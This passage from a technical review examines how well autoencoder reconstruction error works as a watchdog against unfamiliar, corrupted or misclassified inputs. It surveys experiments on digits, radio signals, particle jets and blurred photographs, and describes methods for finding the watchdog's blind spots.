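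Orglmeister and colleagues found the same decline from digits to photographs with their combined score. They trained on some classes in each dataset and treated the rest as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 0.984 for digits, 0.766 for CIFAR-10, 0.690 for CIFAR-100 and 0.624 for TinyImageNet. Squared error generally did worse than their perceptual measure.

An average over classes can hide reversals. *Testing the Test* (2026) left out one CIFAR-10 class at a time and trained on the other nine. Some of the missing classes received higher anomaly scores than the familiar photographs, as they should, but others received lower ones. The experiment applied three standard scores based on distance or isolation to the raw pixels, so it isn't direct evidence about reconstruction error. But the digit results above have the same defect, since their mediocre but seemingly usable average of 0.677 includes a 0.131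 for the digit 1.

### Radio signals

In *Classification of Common Waveforms Including a Watchdog for Unknown Signals*, Fredieu, Bui and colleagues (2021) tested a watchdog on radio signals instead of images. Their classifier sorts signals into four types, three used in communications and one in radar. Each signal first goes to the autoencoder, which reconstructs the signal's power spectrum (its power at each frequency). They generated 40,000 training signals, 10,000 of each type. The test set had 400 signals of each of the four known types and four unknown ones: AM, FM, Bluetooth and white noise.

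They had planned to use a single upper threshold, but some unknown signals had lower errors than any known signal. They therefore added a lower threshold and accepted only signals with errors between the lowest and highest found in training. This didn't work well either, with an accuracy of only about 60% even for clear signals. The radar and communications signals had very different errors, and the errors of many unknown signals fell in the gap between them.

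Giving radar and communications separate ranges raised accuracy to over 95% when the signal and noise were equally strong. Giving each of the four types its own range worked about as well, and slightly better in heavy noise.

Those tests added only random noise to the signals. With fading and other distortions as well, the version with two ranges had these accuracies:

| Signal strength relative to noise | Accuracy |
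|---|---|
| Above 0 dB (signal stronger) | 100% |
| 0 dB (equal) | 85.3% |
| −5 dB | 78.1% |
| −10 dB (noise ten times stronger) | 56.5% |

If these accuracies cover both halves of the test set, known and unknown signals, 56.5% is little better than guessing. The researchers trained the autoencoder only on signals at least as strong as the noise, because they could not find a stable threshold when they included weaker ones.

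The 100% is less impressive than it looks for two reasons. First, Fredieu and colleagues found the low errors and the gap during testing and then redesigned the thresholds around them, so the four unknown signal types helped shape the watchdog they were supposed to test. A fifth type, kept back until the end, would have been a better check. Second, the Bluetooth signals had a different sampling rate from the training signals and lasted ten times as long, so the watchdog may have reacted to the recording format rather than the signal type.

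### Choosing a fair test

Image collections also differ in format, brightness, sharpness and framing. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) traces an inflated improvement in detection to this kind of difference, where a detector responds to which dataset an image came from rather than to anything new in it. For example, even the untrained decoder in the 2021 test of shared watchdogs had different average errors for digits and clothing, simply because the clothing images are greyer.

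A simple safeguard is to repeat the test with a trivial score, such as the image's average brightness. If brightness separates the two collections almost as well as the watchdog does, the test can't show that the watchdog has learned anything useful.

Digits against clothing is still worth running as a first check, because a digit watchdog that fails it is probably broken. Passing it means little. Yoon and colleagues trained one autoencoder on all ten digits and tried it on a range of unfamiliar images:

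| Unfamiliar images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Clothing | close to 1 |
| Uniform grey images | 0.934 |
| Omniglot (handwritten characters from many alphabets) | 0.885 |
| Fragments of MNIST digits | 0.523 |

The same watchdog looks excellent or worthless depending on the row. The lower rows are more informative because characters from other alphabets and digits cut in half by the scanner resemble what a digit reader might receive by mistake.

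Flipping the familiar images tests the watchdog when it can't rely on differences between datasets, since a flipped image has exactly the same pixel values as the original. Graham and colleagues turned images upside down and got AUROCs of 0.590 for clothing, 0.532 for faces, 0.501 for CIFAR-10 and 0.499 for house numbers. Their autoencoders reconstructed upside-down faces almost as well as upright ones, even though they had never trained on upside-down faces. Mirror images gave AUROCs between 0.499 and 0.504, but this is less of a failing because the mirror image of a cat is still an ordinary picture of a cat.

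Results for different unfamiliar datasets should be reported separately. Yoon and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 autoencoder on five sets and got AUROCs of 0.006 for uniform grey, 0.175 for house numbers, 0.650 for clothing, 0.655 for faces and 1.0 for noise. The average is 0.50, the same as random guessing. An engineer who saw only the average would not know that this watchdog detects noise perfectly but usually rates house numbers as more familiar than CIFAR-10 images.

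Testing in both directions is useful even though a deployed watchdog works in only one. If the AUROC is high in one direction and far below 0.5 in the other, the error probably depends more on how hard an image is to reconstruct than on whether it is familiar. The watchdog will then tend to miss unfamiliar inputs that are simpler than its training images, including kinds the engineer never thought to test.

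One training run is not enough to judge how well an autoencoder detects unfamiliar inputs. Yoon and colleagues trained a modified autoencoder ten times for each missing digit. When the missing digit was 7, the average AUROC was 0.975 with a standard error of 0.024, which implies that single runs typically differed from the average by about 0.08. For the digit 2, the corresponding figure was only 0.003. An engineer who trains a single network can't tell how much results vary between runs, so a difference of 0.05 between two designs may be due to chance.

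Any unfamiliar images used for tuning should come from a different source than those in the final test. Yoon and colleagues, for example, chose their settings using uniform grey images, then tested on the missing digits.

To test the traffic-sign watchdog fairly, the engineer might leave two or three kinds of sign out of training and use them as unfamiliar inputs, along with foreign signs, crops of advertisements from the same cameras, and plain images such as a blank wall or the sky. The CIFAR photographs could stay in as the easy case. The engineer would train the autoencoder perhaps ten times, set each threshold for a 1% false alarm rate on held-out images of familiar signs, and report the detection rate for each kind of unfamiliar input, with its spread across runs.

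## Finding unfamiliar inputs that the autoencoder copies well

An autoencoder can copy an unfamiliar input so accurately that the error stays below the threshold and the watchdog doesn't flag it. Yoon and colleagues named this failure outlier reconstruction. For example, an autoencoder trained on photographs copies house numbers better than it copies new photographs, and one trained on every digit except 1 copies 1s better than most of the digits in its training set.

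An autoencoder can copy unfamiliar inputs well because training lowers the error on familiar inputs but does nothing to keep it high elsewhere. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, a paper from the CMS experiment at the CERN particle physics laboratory, describes this in terms of the region of inputs with errors below the threshold. Training makes this region cover the familiar data but doesn't prevent it from extending further, and the watchdog won't flag any unfamiliar input that falls inside it.

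Unfamiliar images that end up in the training set have the same effect. Bouman and Heskes cite several studies in which autoencoders fairly easily copied anomalies from their own training data. Cleaning the data solves that problem, but autoencoders can also reconstruct anomalies well when the training data contain none.

### Zero error far from the data

For a linear autoencoder, Bouman and Heskes prove that some inputs have zero error however far they are from the training data. The copy of an input $x$ is its projection $WW^\top x$, where the columns of $W$ are perpendicular and have length 1. Choose any code $c$ and let $a = Wc$ be the input that the decoder builds from it. Since $W^\top W$ is the identity matrix,

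$$WW^\top a = W(W^\top W)c = Wc = a$$

The copy equals the input, so the error is zero. The proof holds for $c$ of any length. If no training input has a code longer than $R$, then $a$ is at least $\lVert c \rVert - R$ away from all of them, and we can make that distance as large as we like by choosing a longer $c$.

If the training data lie on the line between (−1, −1) and (1, 1), a linear autoencoder with a one-number bottleneck copies (100, 100) perfectly, although the nearest training point is 140 away. The input (1, 0) is 0.71 from the training data and has an error of 0.71, so the watchdog would flag it before (100, 100). Real data scatter around such a line, so nearly every familiar input would also have a higher error than (100, 100).

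An image can't be this extreme, because its pixels stay between 0 and 1. The example applies more directly to a watchdog on machine sensors, where a temperature and a pressure that normally rise together could both rise to a hundred times their usual values without triggering an alarm.

### Beyond the edge and between clusters

Nonlinear layers don't necessarily prevent this. Because a ReLU unit changes only negative values, a ReLU network is linear, apart from an added constant, until some unit switches on or off. As an input moves away from the data in a straight line, it eventually passes the last switching point, after which the copy also moves in a straight line. If the copy moves in the same direction and at the same rate as the input, the error stays constant however far the input goes; otherwise, the error grows.

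A one-unit network shows both cases. For training data between (0, 0) and (1, 1), let the code be $z = \max(0, (x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{2})$ and the copy be $z \times (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The network copies (100, 100) perfectly, as before. For (−100, −100), the unit outputs 0, so the copy is (0, 0) and the error is about 141.

Bouman and Heskes found similar patterns in small networks with two inputs and a one-number bottleneck. After training on 100 points from a single round cluster, a ReLU network copied points in an area well outside the cluster almost perfectly, with lower errors than in much of the cluster itself. In the opposite direction, the encoder and decoder matched less well, but some errors were still too low to be safe. Networks trained on points around a parabola had even larger areas like this.

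Sigmoid units level off for very high and very low inputs, which makes distant points hard to copy. The sigmoid network trained on one cluster had low errors only around the data. This advantage is hard to use because deep networks made entirely of sigmoids are difficult to train. Bouman and Heskes expect the usual image autoencoder, which ends in a sigmoid, to be less prone to copying distant points well than a network without the final sigmoid.

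A second problem, which sigmoids don't solve, arises when the familiar data form separate clusters. A decoder is continuous, so if one code produces a 0 and another produces a 1, the codes on a path between them produce images that change gradually from the 0 to the 1. Some of those images are neither digit, and if the encoder maps one of them back to roughly the code that produced it, the image's reconstruction error will be low.

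Yoon and colleagues demonstrated this with two separate patches of points and an autoencoder that encoded each point as a single number. The decoder's outputs formed a curve that ran through both patches and across the gap between them. Some points in the gap were closer to the curve than familiar points near the edges of a patch, so they had lower errors. Bouman and Heskes trained a sigmoid network on two clusters and also found a band of low error between the clusters. Many points in the band had lower errors than some familiar points, though none had a lower error than every familiar point.

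### Images that are not digits

To look for the same fault in an image network, Bouman and Heskes trained convolutional autoencoders with a two-number bottleneck on a few MNIST digits, so each code was a point on a plane. They decoded each point into an image, passed that image through the whole autoencoder and recorded the reconstruction error.

When the familiar digits were 4, 5 and 7, an area of low error lay outside the region of the training codes. The code (−4.2, −5.2) produced an image that shared some features with the training digits but resembled none of them. When the familiar digits were 0 and 1, the lowest error was at (0.535, −0.353), on the border between the two classes. The image there was a mixture of a 0 and a 1.

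| Familiar digits | Image | Reported loss | RMSE if the loss is a sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 7 | Decoded non-digit | 0.014 | 0.004 |
| 4, 5, 7 | Best-copied training image | 8.47 | 0.104 |
| 0, 1 | Decoded mixture | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| 0, 1 | Best-copied training image | 1.61 | 0.045 |

The last column assumes that the losses are sums over the 784 pixels, since values above 1 can't be the averages that the paper describes. The comparison works only if the small losses are sums too. That seems likely because Bouman and Heskes treat any loss below 0.1 as nearly perfect copying, and an average loss of 0.1 would be worse than a digit autoencoder's typical error on clothing.

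Both non-digits would pass at any threshold that accepts even one training image. But this comparison favors the decoded images, because they lie exactly on the surface of images that the decoder can produce. Real handwriting has small irregularities that keep it off that surface, and an autoencoder with a two-number code copies it crudely. Even the best-copied 4, 5 or 7 had a higher RMSE than the 0.086 average for digits in Bui and Marks's first experiment. Like the non-digits, a decoded image of a good 7 might have a lower error than any real 7.

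The experiments prove that such inputs exist, but they don't show how often a digit reader would receive one by accident. Bouman and Heskes warn that an attacker could make one deliberately.

Copying an unfamiliar input well isn't always a fault. At the edge of the region for 1s, the same search found another area with low errors and few training images. It contained unusually slanted 1s, which a digit watchdog should accept.

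### A fault that comes and goes

Bouman and Heskes found the problem in only some networks, depending on which digits were familiar and on the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights. In some cases a region of low error disappeared after one pass through the training data and reappeared after the next. Two watchdogs with the same design, training images and average error may therefore have different blind spots.

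Training for longer can make detection worse. The CMS physicists trained an autoencoder on simulated jets, which are sprays of particles from a collision. The familiar jets came from top quarks, and the unfamiliar ones came from a hypothetical form of dark matter. The AUROC rose early in training, then fell and settled near 0.5, even though the error on familiar jets had reached its minimum. Choosing the network with the lowest held-out error would therefore have given a detector no better than guessing.

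The physicists suspected that the bottleneck was too wide, since it had six numbers for eight inputs. They tried five, four, three and two numbers and got the same result. Autoencoders had done well in earlier studies, where the familiar jets were simpler. Jets from top quarks are more varied, and of all ordinary jets, they are the most like the hypothetical ones.

Stopping training when the AUROC peaked would have given a better detector, but calculating the AUROC requires unfamiliar examples. Without them, an engineer can't tell from the training curve when detection starts to decline.

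### Learned ranges that are too broad or too narrow

Yamaç and colleagues describe the fault in terms of the autoencoder's learned range, the set of all copies it can produce. The watchdog misses unfamiliar inputs when this range is broad enough to include them, and rejects familiar inputs when the range is too narrow to include them.

Suppose every familiar input has three values and lies on one of two axes, like (1, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 0). The autoencoder's ideal range is these two axes, which Yamaç and colleagues call the union. The smallest flat subspace that contains both axes is a plane, which they call the join. The input (1, 1, 0) is in this plane but on neither axis. The table gives the errors of autoencoders that always output the point in their range nearest to the input.

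| Learned range | (1, 0, 0) familiar | (0, 1, 0) familiar | (1, 1, 0) unfamiliar | (0, 0, 1) unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both axes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The whole plane | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| First axis only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagonal line through (1, 1, 0) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 1 |

A linear autoencoder can't learn the first row, because if it copies (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) perfectly, it must also copy their sum, (1, 1, 0). With a two-number bottleneck, it learns the plane and misses every anomaly in it. With a one-number bottleneck, it can't copy all of the familiar data. If the data vary equally along both axes, the last two rows have the same average squared error on familiar inputs. Training minimizes that average, so it doesn't favor either row. The diagonal is worse for a watchdog because it gives the unfamiliar (1, 1, 0) a lower reconstruction error than either familiar input.

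Yamaç and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data of this kind, with familiar points near two lines and anomalies elsewhere in the same plane:

| Network | Average error, familiar | Average error, unfamiliar | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, two-number code | 0.143 | 0.136 | 0.456 |
| ReLU, two-number code | 0.244 | 1.624 | 1.000 |
| Linear, one-number code | 1.386 | 1.435 | 0.422 |

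The ReLU network copied familiar points slightly less accurately than the linear network of the same width, but it separated familiar from unfamiliar points perfectly. Nonlinear layers make a good range possible but don't guarantee one, because the usual training loss doesn't penalize a range that is too broad.

When the bottleneck is too narrow, the network tends to keep the features that all types of familiar input share. Yamaç and colleagues prove this for a simplified linear case with $M$ equally common types. A feature that varies in every type contributes its full variance to the total, while a feature that varies in only one type contributes $1/M$ of its variance within that type. With ten types, the network keeps a feature found in only one type ahead of a shared feature only if its variance within that type is more than ten times as large. The first features the network drops are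 therefore those that distinguish one type from another.

A test by Yoon and colleagues on real digits fits this picture. They trained autoencoders of different widths on the digits 0 to 8 and used 9 as the unfamiliar digit:

| Bottleneck width | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.626 | 0.748 | 0.825 | 0.614 | 0.525 | 0.506 | 0.546 | 0.556 |

A width of 8 did much better than 4 or 16, but finding it required a supply of 9s.

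The account has two gaps. It depends on the autoencoder always outputting the nearest point in its range, which an ordinary autoencoder may not do. Also, in the example with two axes, the ideal range still contains (100, 0, 0), which may be far from any training input. The range must therefore exclude points far from the data as well as mixtures of familiar types.

### Why 1s pass and 8s do not

Yamaç and colleagues applied the idea to their rebuilt autoencoder for 4s, 5s and 7s. Widening its bottleneck from two numbers to nine improved detection, so the original was probably too narrow, but the wider network still failed to flag many 1s.

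They also counted alarms for each digit, at thresholds that about 3% of held-out familiar images exceeded. They used a larger model with a second small autoencoder between the encoder and decoder, so the alarm rates for a plain autoencoder may differ.

| Digit | Role | Flagged by reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Unfamiliar | 96.5% |
| 0 | Unfamiliar | 95.2% |
| 8 | Unfamiliar | 87.6% |
| 3 | Unfamiliar | 82.7% |
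| 6 | Unfamiliar | 58.1% |
| 1 | Unfamiliar | 12.3% |
| 9 | Unfamiliar | 10.1% |
| 4, 5, 7 | Familiar | 1.7%, 5.0%, 2.3% |

Their explanation is that an 8 lies outside the learned range. The encoder discards what makes it an 8 and leaves a code resembling that of a 5, so the copy looks like a 5 and differs greatly from the original. A 1 lies inside the range without belonging to any familiar digit, as (1, 1, 0) does in the plane. This is plausible, since 4s and 7s both contain a long stroke much like a 1.

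The second autoencoder, which was trained to reproduce the codes of familiar digits and correct altered ones, provides some evidence for this. It changed the codes of 57.6% of the 1s enough to exceed a separate threshold, compared with 12.4% of the 8s. The codes of 1s therefore still held information that set them apart from familiar digits, while the codes of 8s had mostly lost it.

But the low error of 1s may also have another cause. In the larger model, the final copies of 1s often looked like 7s, so accurate copying can't explain why the reconstruction error flagged only 12.3% of the 1s. A 1 has so little ink that even a wrong copy may differ from it in relatively few pixels, which keeps the squared error low.

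The 9s are a bigger problem, because 87% of them passed both thresholds. They may be too close to the familiar 4s and 7s for either score to separate them.

The choice of familiar digits matters too. These are the AUROCs of plain autoencoders with nine-number bottlenecks, averaged over five seeds:

| Familiar digits | AUROC on the remaining digits |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 5, 7, 8 | 0.910 |
| 4, 5, 7 | 0.893 |
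| 2, 3, 6, 9 | 0.829 |
| 0, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 | 0.704 |

The best result is the only one where 1 is a familiar digit. In the worst result, 1 is one of only three unfamiliar digits, and the network has learned seven others whose parts it can reuse to copy unfamiliar ones. Adding classes to a classifier may therefore weaken its watchdog, even if nothing is wrong with the new classes.

### Other explanations

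Some researchers think autoencoders reconstruct unfamiliar inputs well because they learn to pass every input through unchanged. This does happen when nothing forces the network to compress. When Yoon and colleagues gave an autoencoder a three-number code for two-number inputs, it copied every input almost perfectly.

Cai and colleagues reply that a small enough bottleneck makes plain copying impossible. Their chest X-ray experiment suggests that plain copying may not happen even with a large bottleneck. The layer before the bottleneck had 1,024 numbers, and errors stopped falling once the bottleneck was wider than 512. Beyond that width, abnormal X-rays still had higher errors than normal ones, so the network wasn't copying everything equally well.

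An autoencoder that is incapable of plain copying can still reconstruct outliers. A narrow bottleneck, for example, limits how many kinds of image a network can reproduce, but doesn't determine which kinds. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their networks still reproduced some abnormal regions, which they attribute to neural networks' ability to generalize. Bouman and Heskes's digit networks reproduced non-digits even though their two-number bottleneck was far too narrow for plain copying. Yoon and colleagues' autoencoder, trained on all ten digits, failed to reproduce a shirt but did reproduce blank images and characters from other alphabets.

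A second explanation, which Bouman and Heskes trace to work on variational autoencoders, is that familiar and unfamiliar images share simple features such as edges and curves. This suggests what the extra images in an overly broad range contain. Yoon and colleagues tested the explanation by joining the top half of one digit to the bottom half of another. An autoencoder trained on ordinary digits distinguished these hybrids from ordinary digits with an AUROC of only 0.761. It seems to copy each part separately, whether or not the parts belong together. Yoon and colleagues suspect that wide codes make this easier, because they spread an image over many numbers that the decoder can recombine.

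The third explanation is that unfamiliar inputs produce smaller activations (the values inside the network) than familiar ones. This may apply to dark or blank images, but it can't be the general cause, because the linear autoencoder copies both (1, 1) and (100, 100) perfectly, even though the code for (100, 100) is a hundred times larger.

The best-supported explanation for images is that the autoencoder learns to copy too broad a range of them, including some new combinations of familiar parts. It accounts for the non-digits, the hybrids and many of the missing digits, but an engineer can't use it to predict which inputs a particular network will fail to flag.

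### Searching the latent space

Bouman and Heskes recommend checking every trained nonlinear autoencoder for this fault. The check uses the decoder to produce candidate images, so it requires no unfamiliar data:

1. Choose a code and decode it into an image.
2. Pass the image through the whole autoencoder and calculate its error.
3. Keep the image if its error is below the alarm threshold.
4. Compare the images kept with the training data, and look for any that a person would not accept as familiar.

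In the last step, a person has to judge which of the decoded images with low errors are not legitimate digits. Many will be good digits, and others will be rare but legitimate, like the slanted 1s. Running the classifier on the rest shows which ones it would label confidently, and those are the most dangerous.

With a two-number code, the engineer can test a grid. A hundred values for each number give 10,000 images, which a computer can process quickly. With the 16-number code of the later Baylor digit autoencoder, even three values for each number would give 43 million images. Bouman and Heskes suggest using gradient descent instead, with limits on how far the code may move. With encoder $g$ and decoder $f$, the search looks for codes that minimize

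$$H(z) = \lVert f(z) - f(g(f(z))) \rVert^2$$

Yoon and colleagues had already automated a search of this kind as part of a training method that suppresses outlier reconstruction. It starts from a random code and repeatedly takes a step that lowers $H$, plus a little random noise:

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \lambda \nabla H(z_t) + \sigma \epsilon_t$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the step size, $\epsilon_t$ is random noise and $\sigma$ sets its strength. In the digit experiments, the search took ten such steps and then 50 more in which it changed the pixels directly. The second stage can find images near the decoder's surface as well as on it. When they ran the search on an autoencoder with only ordinary training, the search produced images that didn't look like digits. They note that these images may have had lower errors than real digits.

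The search should start both far from the training codes and between the codes of different classes. A search limited to outlying codes would find the non-digit from the network trained on 4s, 5s and 7s, but it would miss the mixture of 0 and 1, whose code was on the border between two familiar classes. Decoding the point halfway between the average codes of each pair of classes is a good way to begin because it takes little computation, since ten classes give only 45 pairs.

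Finding one clear non-digit below the threshold proves that the watchdog has a blind spot. A search that finds none is much weaker evidence that no blind spot exists, because it covers only a small part of the space of 16-number codes, and real unfamiliar inputs rarely lie exactly on the decoder's surface. The result also applies to only one set of weights. Blind spots can appear or disappear within a single pass through the training data, so the engineer should search the exact network that will be deployed, and search again after any retraining.

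## Checking corrupted images and the classifier's own mistakes

Even a watchdog without blind spots would answer only one question, whether an input resembles the training data. The user of a classifier usually wants to know whether the label is right. The two answers can combine in four ways:

| | Classifier is right | Classifier is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | An ordinary 7 labelled 7 | An ordinary 7 labelled 1 |
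| Unfamiliar input | A very grainy photograph of a cat labelled "cat" | A jacket labelled 8 |

A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs flags the bottom row, so it accepts the 7 mislabelled as 1 and rejects the correctly labelled cat. A perfect detector of mistakes flags the right-hand column instead. Inputs from new classes can only be in the bottom right cell.

Sometimes an input's unfamiliarity closely tracks the network's error, as on Pomerleau's test drive, where reconstruction error and steering error had a correlation of 0.92. But Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that unfamiliarity is only a stand-in for error, and often a poor one. When they brightened CIFAR-10 test images by factors of 2, 3 and 4, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. The images alone don't determine how much brightening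 should count as unfamiliar. A watchdog that flagged every image at factor 2 would discard about four correct labels for each wrong one, while at factor 4 most of the labels it discarded would be wrong.

They also simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which is easy in a test because researchers know each image's source. When the unfamiliar images belonged to new classes, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the classifier's mistakes because those were on familiar images. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were changed images of known classes.

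In normal use the share could be far higher. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs belong to new classes and the classifier labels 93.7% of the familiar ones correctly. It makes 100 mistakes on the new classes and about 624 on familiar inputs, so a watchdog that flags every new-class input and no familiar ones catches only 14% of the classifier's mistakes.

One of the classifiers misclassified 127 of its own 50,000 training images. Guérin and colleagues left such images out when they fitted a monitor to the classifier's internal features, and the monitor then caught 77% of the classifier's mistakes instead of 75%, with no real loss of precision. An autoencoder would probably gain less from leaving them out, since 127 images barely affect its average error.

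In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) also ask whether the system is operating in the conditions it was designed for. Their example is a network that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. Only 64% of the 12,212 training images came from positions and angles within the intended approach. A watchdog trained on all of them would learn to accept the other 36%, so the researchers removed those images before training it.

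### Noise, blur, rain and murky water

A degraded photograph differs from the clean ones a watchdog was trained on, even if the classifier can still classify it correctly. In September 2026, Yamaç and colleagues tested whether reconstruction error separates degraded photographs the classifier can still classify correctly from those it can't. They trained a small plain autoencoder on 8,693 clean photographs and compared it with the variational autoencoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion, used without retraining.

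A variational autoencoder encodes each image as a range of likely codes, and an extra term in its training loss keeps those ranges close to a standard bell curve. These are the average AUROCs:

| Degradation | Test settings | Plain autoencoder | Variational autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 1 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Blur | 7 | 0.568 | 0.133 |
| Rain | 5 | 0.440 | 0.791 |
| Underwater | 3 | 0.295 | 0.449 |

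Both networks detect noise almost perfectly, but neither is usable for detecting blur. The variational autoencoder nearly always reconstructs a blurred photograph more accurately than a sharp one.

The researchers measured copy quality as the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. For pixels between 0 and 1,

$$\text{PSNR} = -20 \log_{10}(\text{RMSE})$$

so a higher value means a better copy, and 20 decibels more means a tenth of the RMSE. The RMSEs in brackets follow from the formula.

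| Images | Plain autoencoder | Variational autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp video frames | 63.0 dB (0.0007) | 27.6 dB (0.042) |
| The same frames, strongest blur | 62.7 dB (0.0007) | 37.0 dB (0.014) |

The plain autoencoder copies both kinds almost perfectly. Its typical error is less than a fifth of 0.0039, the gap between neighbouring grey levels in an ordinary digital image. Its code has 75% as many numbers as the image, so it has to compress very little.

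The watchdog catches noise because random noise varies independently at every pixel, and a code with 75% as many numbers as the image has to lose some of it. A linear network of that size would lose at least a quarter of the noise's variance. The noise in the test had a standard deviation of 0.098, so the linear network's RMSE would be at least 0.049. The measured PSNR of 26.5 dB corresponds to an RMSE of 0.047, which is close to that minimum. The watchdog's success on noise may therefore owe little to what it learned about photographs.

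The variational autoencoder compresses far more, into a code about a fiftieth the size of the image, and loses fine detail. Blur removes that detail before the network copies the image. For example, if a row of four pixels has values 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8, and the code can store only the average of each pair, the copy is 0.5 throughout, with an RMSE of 0.3. If blur changes the row to 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6, the copy stays the same but the RMSE falls to 0.1.

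More blur makes the failure worse. On 200 video frames at five levels of blur, the variational autoencoder's AUROC fell steadily from 0.355 at the mildest level to 0.035 at the strongest. The watchdog is therefore most likely to accept the most blurred images, which a person would reject first.

*Neural Image Compression* (2023) gives a more general explanation of why corrupted images get high errors. Ordinary photographs consist mostly of gradual changes across the image, and autoencoders tend to copy common kinds of data better than rare ones. Noise adds rapid changes, which are rare, so it raises the error. But by the same reasoning, blur should lower the error, since a blurred photograph has even fewer rapid changes than a sharp one.

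Rain streaks add fine detail, which probably explains why the variational autoencoder did better on rain than on blur. The plain autoencoder detected heavy rain fairly well in one pair of test sets, with an AUROC of 0.820, but scored 0.471 on light rain.

The rain and underwater figures are less reliable than those for noise. For noise and most of the blur tests, the researchers compared each degraded image with a clean version of the same scene. For rain and underwater pictures, they used clean photographs of other scenes, cropped from very high-resolution images with unusually fine detail. On one set of blurred pictures, the plain autoencoder's AUROC was 0.411 when the clean images showed the same scenes and 0.162 when they came from the high-resolution set. Its AUROC of 0.295 on underwater images may also be partly due to the choice of clean images.

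Also flagging unusually low errors would catch strong blur, but it would wrongly flag sharp photographs of a clear sky. It may be simpler to check image properties directly. The runway system of Dario and colleagues measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied its pixel values are) and amount of edges, and flags the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training data. Blur weakens edges, so this check might detect it. Changing the training can also help. A version of the small autoencoder trained to push its copies away from degraded images scored 0.889 on blur.

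### Simple images get low errors

Visually simple images tend to get low reconstruction errors whether or not they are familiar. The blur result is one example, as are the results for the house numbers, the plain grey images and the handwritten 1s.

*Autoencoders for unsupervised anomaly detection in high energy physics* (2021) calls this a "complexity bias". Its images show particle jets, and the number of nonzero pixels is a simple measure of their complexity. The more nonzero pixels a jet had, the worse the autoencoder copied it, whether the researchers trained it on ordinary jets or on the more complex jets from top quarks. Training on top-quark jets improved the copies of those jets, but not enough to overcome the bias, so the network was poor at detecting the simpler ordinary jets.

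*AEROBLADE* (2024), which uses autoencoders from image generators such as Stable Diffusion to detect generated images, reports that reconstruction error also rises with complexity in real photographs. Areas of a single colour are the easiest to reconstruct.

*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) describes the same weakness in diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. With only a little noise added, a model trained on clothing had a lower loss on digits than on clothing. Replacing the autoencoder with a diffusion model therefore doesn't necessarily remove the problem.

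An engineer can check for the bias without any unfamiliar images. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) measures an image's complexity by the size of its PNG file, because PNG is a lossless format that compresses simple pictures into smaller files. With CIFAR-10 as both the training and the test data, every score the paper compared except its own depended strongly on file size. An engineer can plot a watchdog's reconstruction errors against file size for held-out familiar images in minutes. If the errors closely follow file size, the watchdog will probably miss blurred, dark or empty pictures.

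### Changed brightness and two different aims

The choice of aim can change which monitor looks better. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a different CIFAR-10 classifier, one with 79% accuracy. The paper, by the same four researchers as the brightness figures above, compares two monitors on test images with altered lighting. One monitor used features from the classifier's third layer, and the other used features from the encoder of an autoencoder. Neither used reconstruction error. In both, a separate program learned what normal features look like for each class, with a threshold that rejected 30% of the training images.

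They scored the monitors with three measures, which for a classifier reduce to shares of all $n$ test images:

$$\text{Safety Gain} = \frac{\text{wrong and flagged}}{n}, \quad \text{Residual Hazard} = \frac{\text{wrong and accepted}}{n}, \quad \text{Availability Cost} = \frac{\text{right and flagged}}{n}$$

When the aim is to detect changed brightness, "wrong" and "right" mean "altered" and "unaltered". The autoencoder's features had a much higher Safety Gain than the classifier's for this task, but the results for catching mistakes were mixed. The last two rows are calculated from the three measures.

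| Catching the classifier's mistakes | Autoencoder features | Classifier features |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Gain | 0.184 | 0.074 |
| Residual Hazard | 0.140 | 0.251 |
| Availability Cost | 0.304 | 0.154 |
| Share of wrong labels flagged | 57% | 23% |
| Share of right labels flagged | 45% | 23% |

The autoencoder's features caught more mistakes but discarded twice as many correct answers. The researchers attribute these losses to the autoencoder's independence from the classifier, since its features carry no information about the label. That is plausible, but the last two rows show that the classifier's features did no better than chance here, flagging wrong and right labels at the same rate. The autoencoder's features were at least somewhat informative, although a system that discards 45% of its correct labels is hard to use.

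Catching mistakes may itself be only a step towards another aim, such as preventing accidents. In the same paper, a simulated car stopped whenever a monitor without an autoencoder found poor contrast or inconsistent pedestrian detections. On individual images, the monitor caught about three quarters of the detector's errors and had an Availability Cost of only 0.065. Over whole drives, it prevented half of the accidents but cut the time the car spent moving by 80%, because a single false alarm ended the drive.

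### Inputs that fit two classes

Some inputs are familiar but still hard to classify. A handwritten digit with a nearly closed top may be a 4 or a 9, and even a person who knows digits perfectly couldn't say which. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, call an input truly ambiguous if more than one class has a nonzero probability of being correct. More training data wouldn't resolve the ambiguity, because the information is missing from the image.

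They give the example of a program that looks for cancer in ultrasound images. A picture showing an implant may be unfamiliar to the program, but a doctor could label it. A picture with too little information to decide is ambiguous, and the useful answer is a probability that helps the patient decide whether to have more tests. A watchdog that works properly will give no warning about the ambiguous picture.

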